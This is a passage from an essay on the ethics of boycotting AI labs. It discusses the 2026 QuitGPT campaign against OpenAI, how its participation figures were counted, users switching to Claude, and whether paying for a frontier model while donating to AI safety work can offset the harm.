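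If the worried publisher leaves OpenAI without explaining why, her departure looks the same as the cost-cutter's. OpenAI will probably infer that its prices are too high, and might respond with a discount or a better model. Neither would address her objection to the frontier race, and building a better model would intensify that race.

A buyer who says why she is leaving OpenAI lets the lab know that a lower price won't bring her back, and lets other people know that she doesn't support its project. Hirschman placed boycotts on the border between exit and voice, because boycotters leave in order to change a company and promise to return if it does. A useful statement would therefore include her conditions for returning, which could be that OpenAI stop training more capable models until outside evaluators are satisfied with its safeguards.

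Hirschman also saw a danger in exit, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the company then loses its most demanding critics. A bank that spends tens of millions of dollars with a lab could lose real influence by leaving, especially if it has never threatened to leave, while a person with a $20 subscription has little influence to lose.

### QuitGPT and the move to Claude

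QuitGPT, the largest attempted consumer boycott of an AI lab, was more about politics and war than the frontier race. It began in January 2026, and its supporters objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a political fund supporting Donald Trump. At the end of February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and the campaign grew quickly.

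#### How many people quit?

QuitGPT's totals combine several kinds of action.

| QuitGPT's total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 1.2 million, in February | Apparently anyone who ticked any of the boxes on its website |
| 2.5 million, in early March | People who cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott |
| 4 million, later in the year | Website signatures, shares on social media and data on app use |
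| 4.5 million | Everyone who joined, including an estimated 200,000 who cancelled a subscription |

A reader of NickLaing's forum post, originally titled *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, noticed that cancelling was only one of the boxes. *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (FOX 13 News) explains what the March total covered, and *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Tom's Guide) does the same for the 4 million. The organisers gave the estimate of 200,000 cancellations in an interview with the newsletter that published *Raving Against the Machine*, and the newsletter had not verified it.

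Some supporters overstated what the totals showed. In early March, Socrates (2026) wrote in *Why I Cancelled ChatGPT and Switched to Claude* that more than 1.5 million people had cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT, though many of those counted may only have shared a post.

Figures from outside the campaign also show a strong reaction. After the Pentagon deal, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at a rate 295% above usual, and downloads fell by 13%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. One-star reviews rose by 775% in a day. Without the usual number of uninstalls, we can't work out how many people the 295% represents. Uninstalls also don't measure cancellations, since people can delete the app and keep paying, or cancel and keep the app.

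If 200,000 people each cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI lost $48 million a year, about 0.1% of the nearly $50 billion in annualised revenue that it reportedly told investors about in October. ChatGPT kept growing despite the boycott, from more than 900 million weekly users in March to more than a billion by August, though it might have grown faster without it.

#### Leaving one lab for another

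Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026) reports that QuitGPT recommended some services for their privacy or because they were open source, including Confer, Alpine and Lumo, but also recommended Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Socrates told readers to switch to Claude, which had become the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. Nobody seems to have counted how many people switched from ChatGPT to Claude.

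Claude was a reasonable choice for someone who objected to OpenAI's Pentagon deal, though a commenter on NickLaing's post pointed out that Anthropic had already agreed in December to let the government use its models for missile and cyber defence. Switching to Claude achieves very little for someone who objects to the frontier race, because if all 200,000 bought a $20 Claude subscription, Anthropic gained the $48 million that OpenAI lost.

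Some buyers who switched may even have become more complicit in Kutz's sense. Someone who used ChatGPT only as a writing tool had no stake in OpenAI's success, but if they now subscribe to Claude because they want Anthropic to win, they are no longer just buying a tool and have started to take part in Anthropic's project. They may still be right that the race would be safer with Anthropic in front.

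The campaign was also about what OpenAI did with its models and its executives' money. OpenAI could respond by changing its military or political policy and still train its next model just as quickly. Bregman deliberately chose a narrow target because he believes successful boycotts focus on one vulnerable company. A boycott of the frontier race cannot easily do this, because its supporters object to several companies at once and need an alternative for users.

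### Paying the lab and donating to safety work

Some people argue that a productive user should keep the best model and donate to AI safety. Suppose someone pays $240 a year for Claude and would lose two hours a month by switching to an open-weight model. If their time is worth $30 an hour, Claude saves them $720 a year, leaving $480 to donate after the subscription. If 66 cents of each subscription dollar is available for research, as the averages for Anthropic suggest, they also provide about $158 a year for frontier research. To offset the harm from that research, each donated dollar has to undo the harm from about 33 cents of it.

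That sounds achievable, especially since the labs spend far more on capabilities than the whole world spends on safety. If the donation is smaller, each dollar has to undo more harm. The LessWrong commenter who thought less than a dollar a month would be enough was proposing at most $12 a year, so each dollar would have to undo the harm from about $13 of research.

The argument depends on several things that the donor may not be able to check:

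- **The frontier model has to save the time.** The best open-weight models are only a few months behind, and for many tasks the user might lose nothing by switching.
- **The time has to become money.** An employee on a fixed salary who finishes early has no more to give than before, and some people who plan to donate never do.
- **The donation has to pay for something extra.** Large foundations may already fund the best safety projects, and a project that cannot find qualified staff may have little use for another $480.
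- **The work has to reduce the risk.** Research that makes models more reliable can also make them easier to sell.

People often dislike offsetting because it seems to let them buy permission to do wrong. A donor to an animal charity might save more chickens than they eat, but this doesn't help the chickens they eat. The case for offsetting is stronger in AI safety, because an AI subscription slightly raises a risk to everyone, and a good enough donation to AI safety lowers the same risk for the same people. On the causal view, a donor who correctly calculated that their donation offset the added risk would bear no remaining responsibility for it.

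For Kutz, a customer who has joined a lab's project remains part of it even after paying someone to oppose it, so the sums do not settle the matter. Lepora and Goodin would allow that paying the lab might be the lesser evil if the donation did enough good. But they think people who choose a lesser evil should still recognise it as an evil and admit that they are contributing to a wrong, even if their intentions are good.

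The donor should also compare this plan with switching and donating anyway. In the example, switching frees the $240 spent on the subscription, and the user can give that away without working out how much safety research offsets a dollar of frontier research. Keeping Claude lets them give twice as much, but only if it saves two hours a month and they donate the value of every hour saved.
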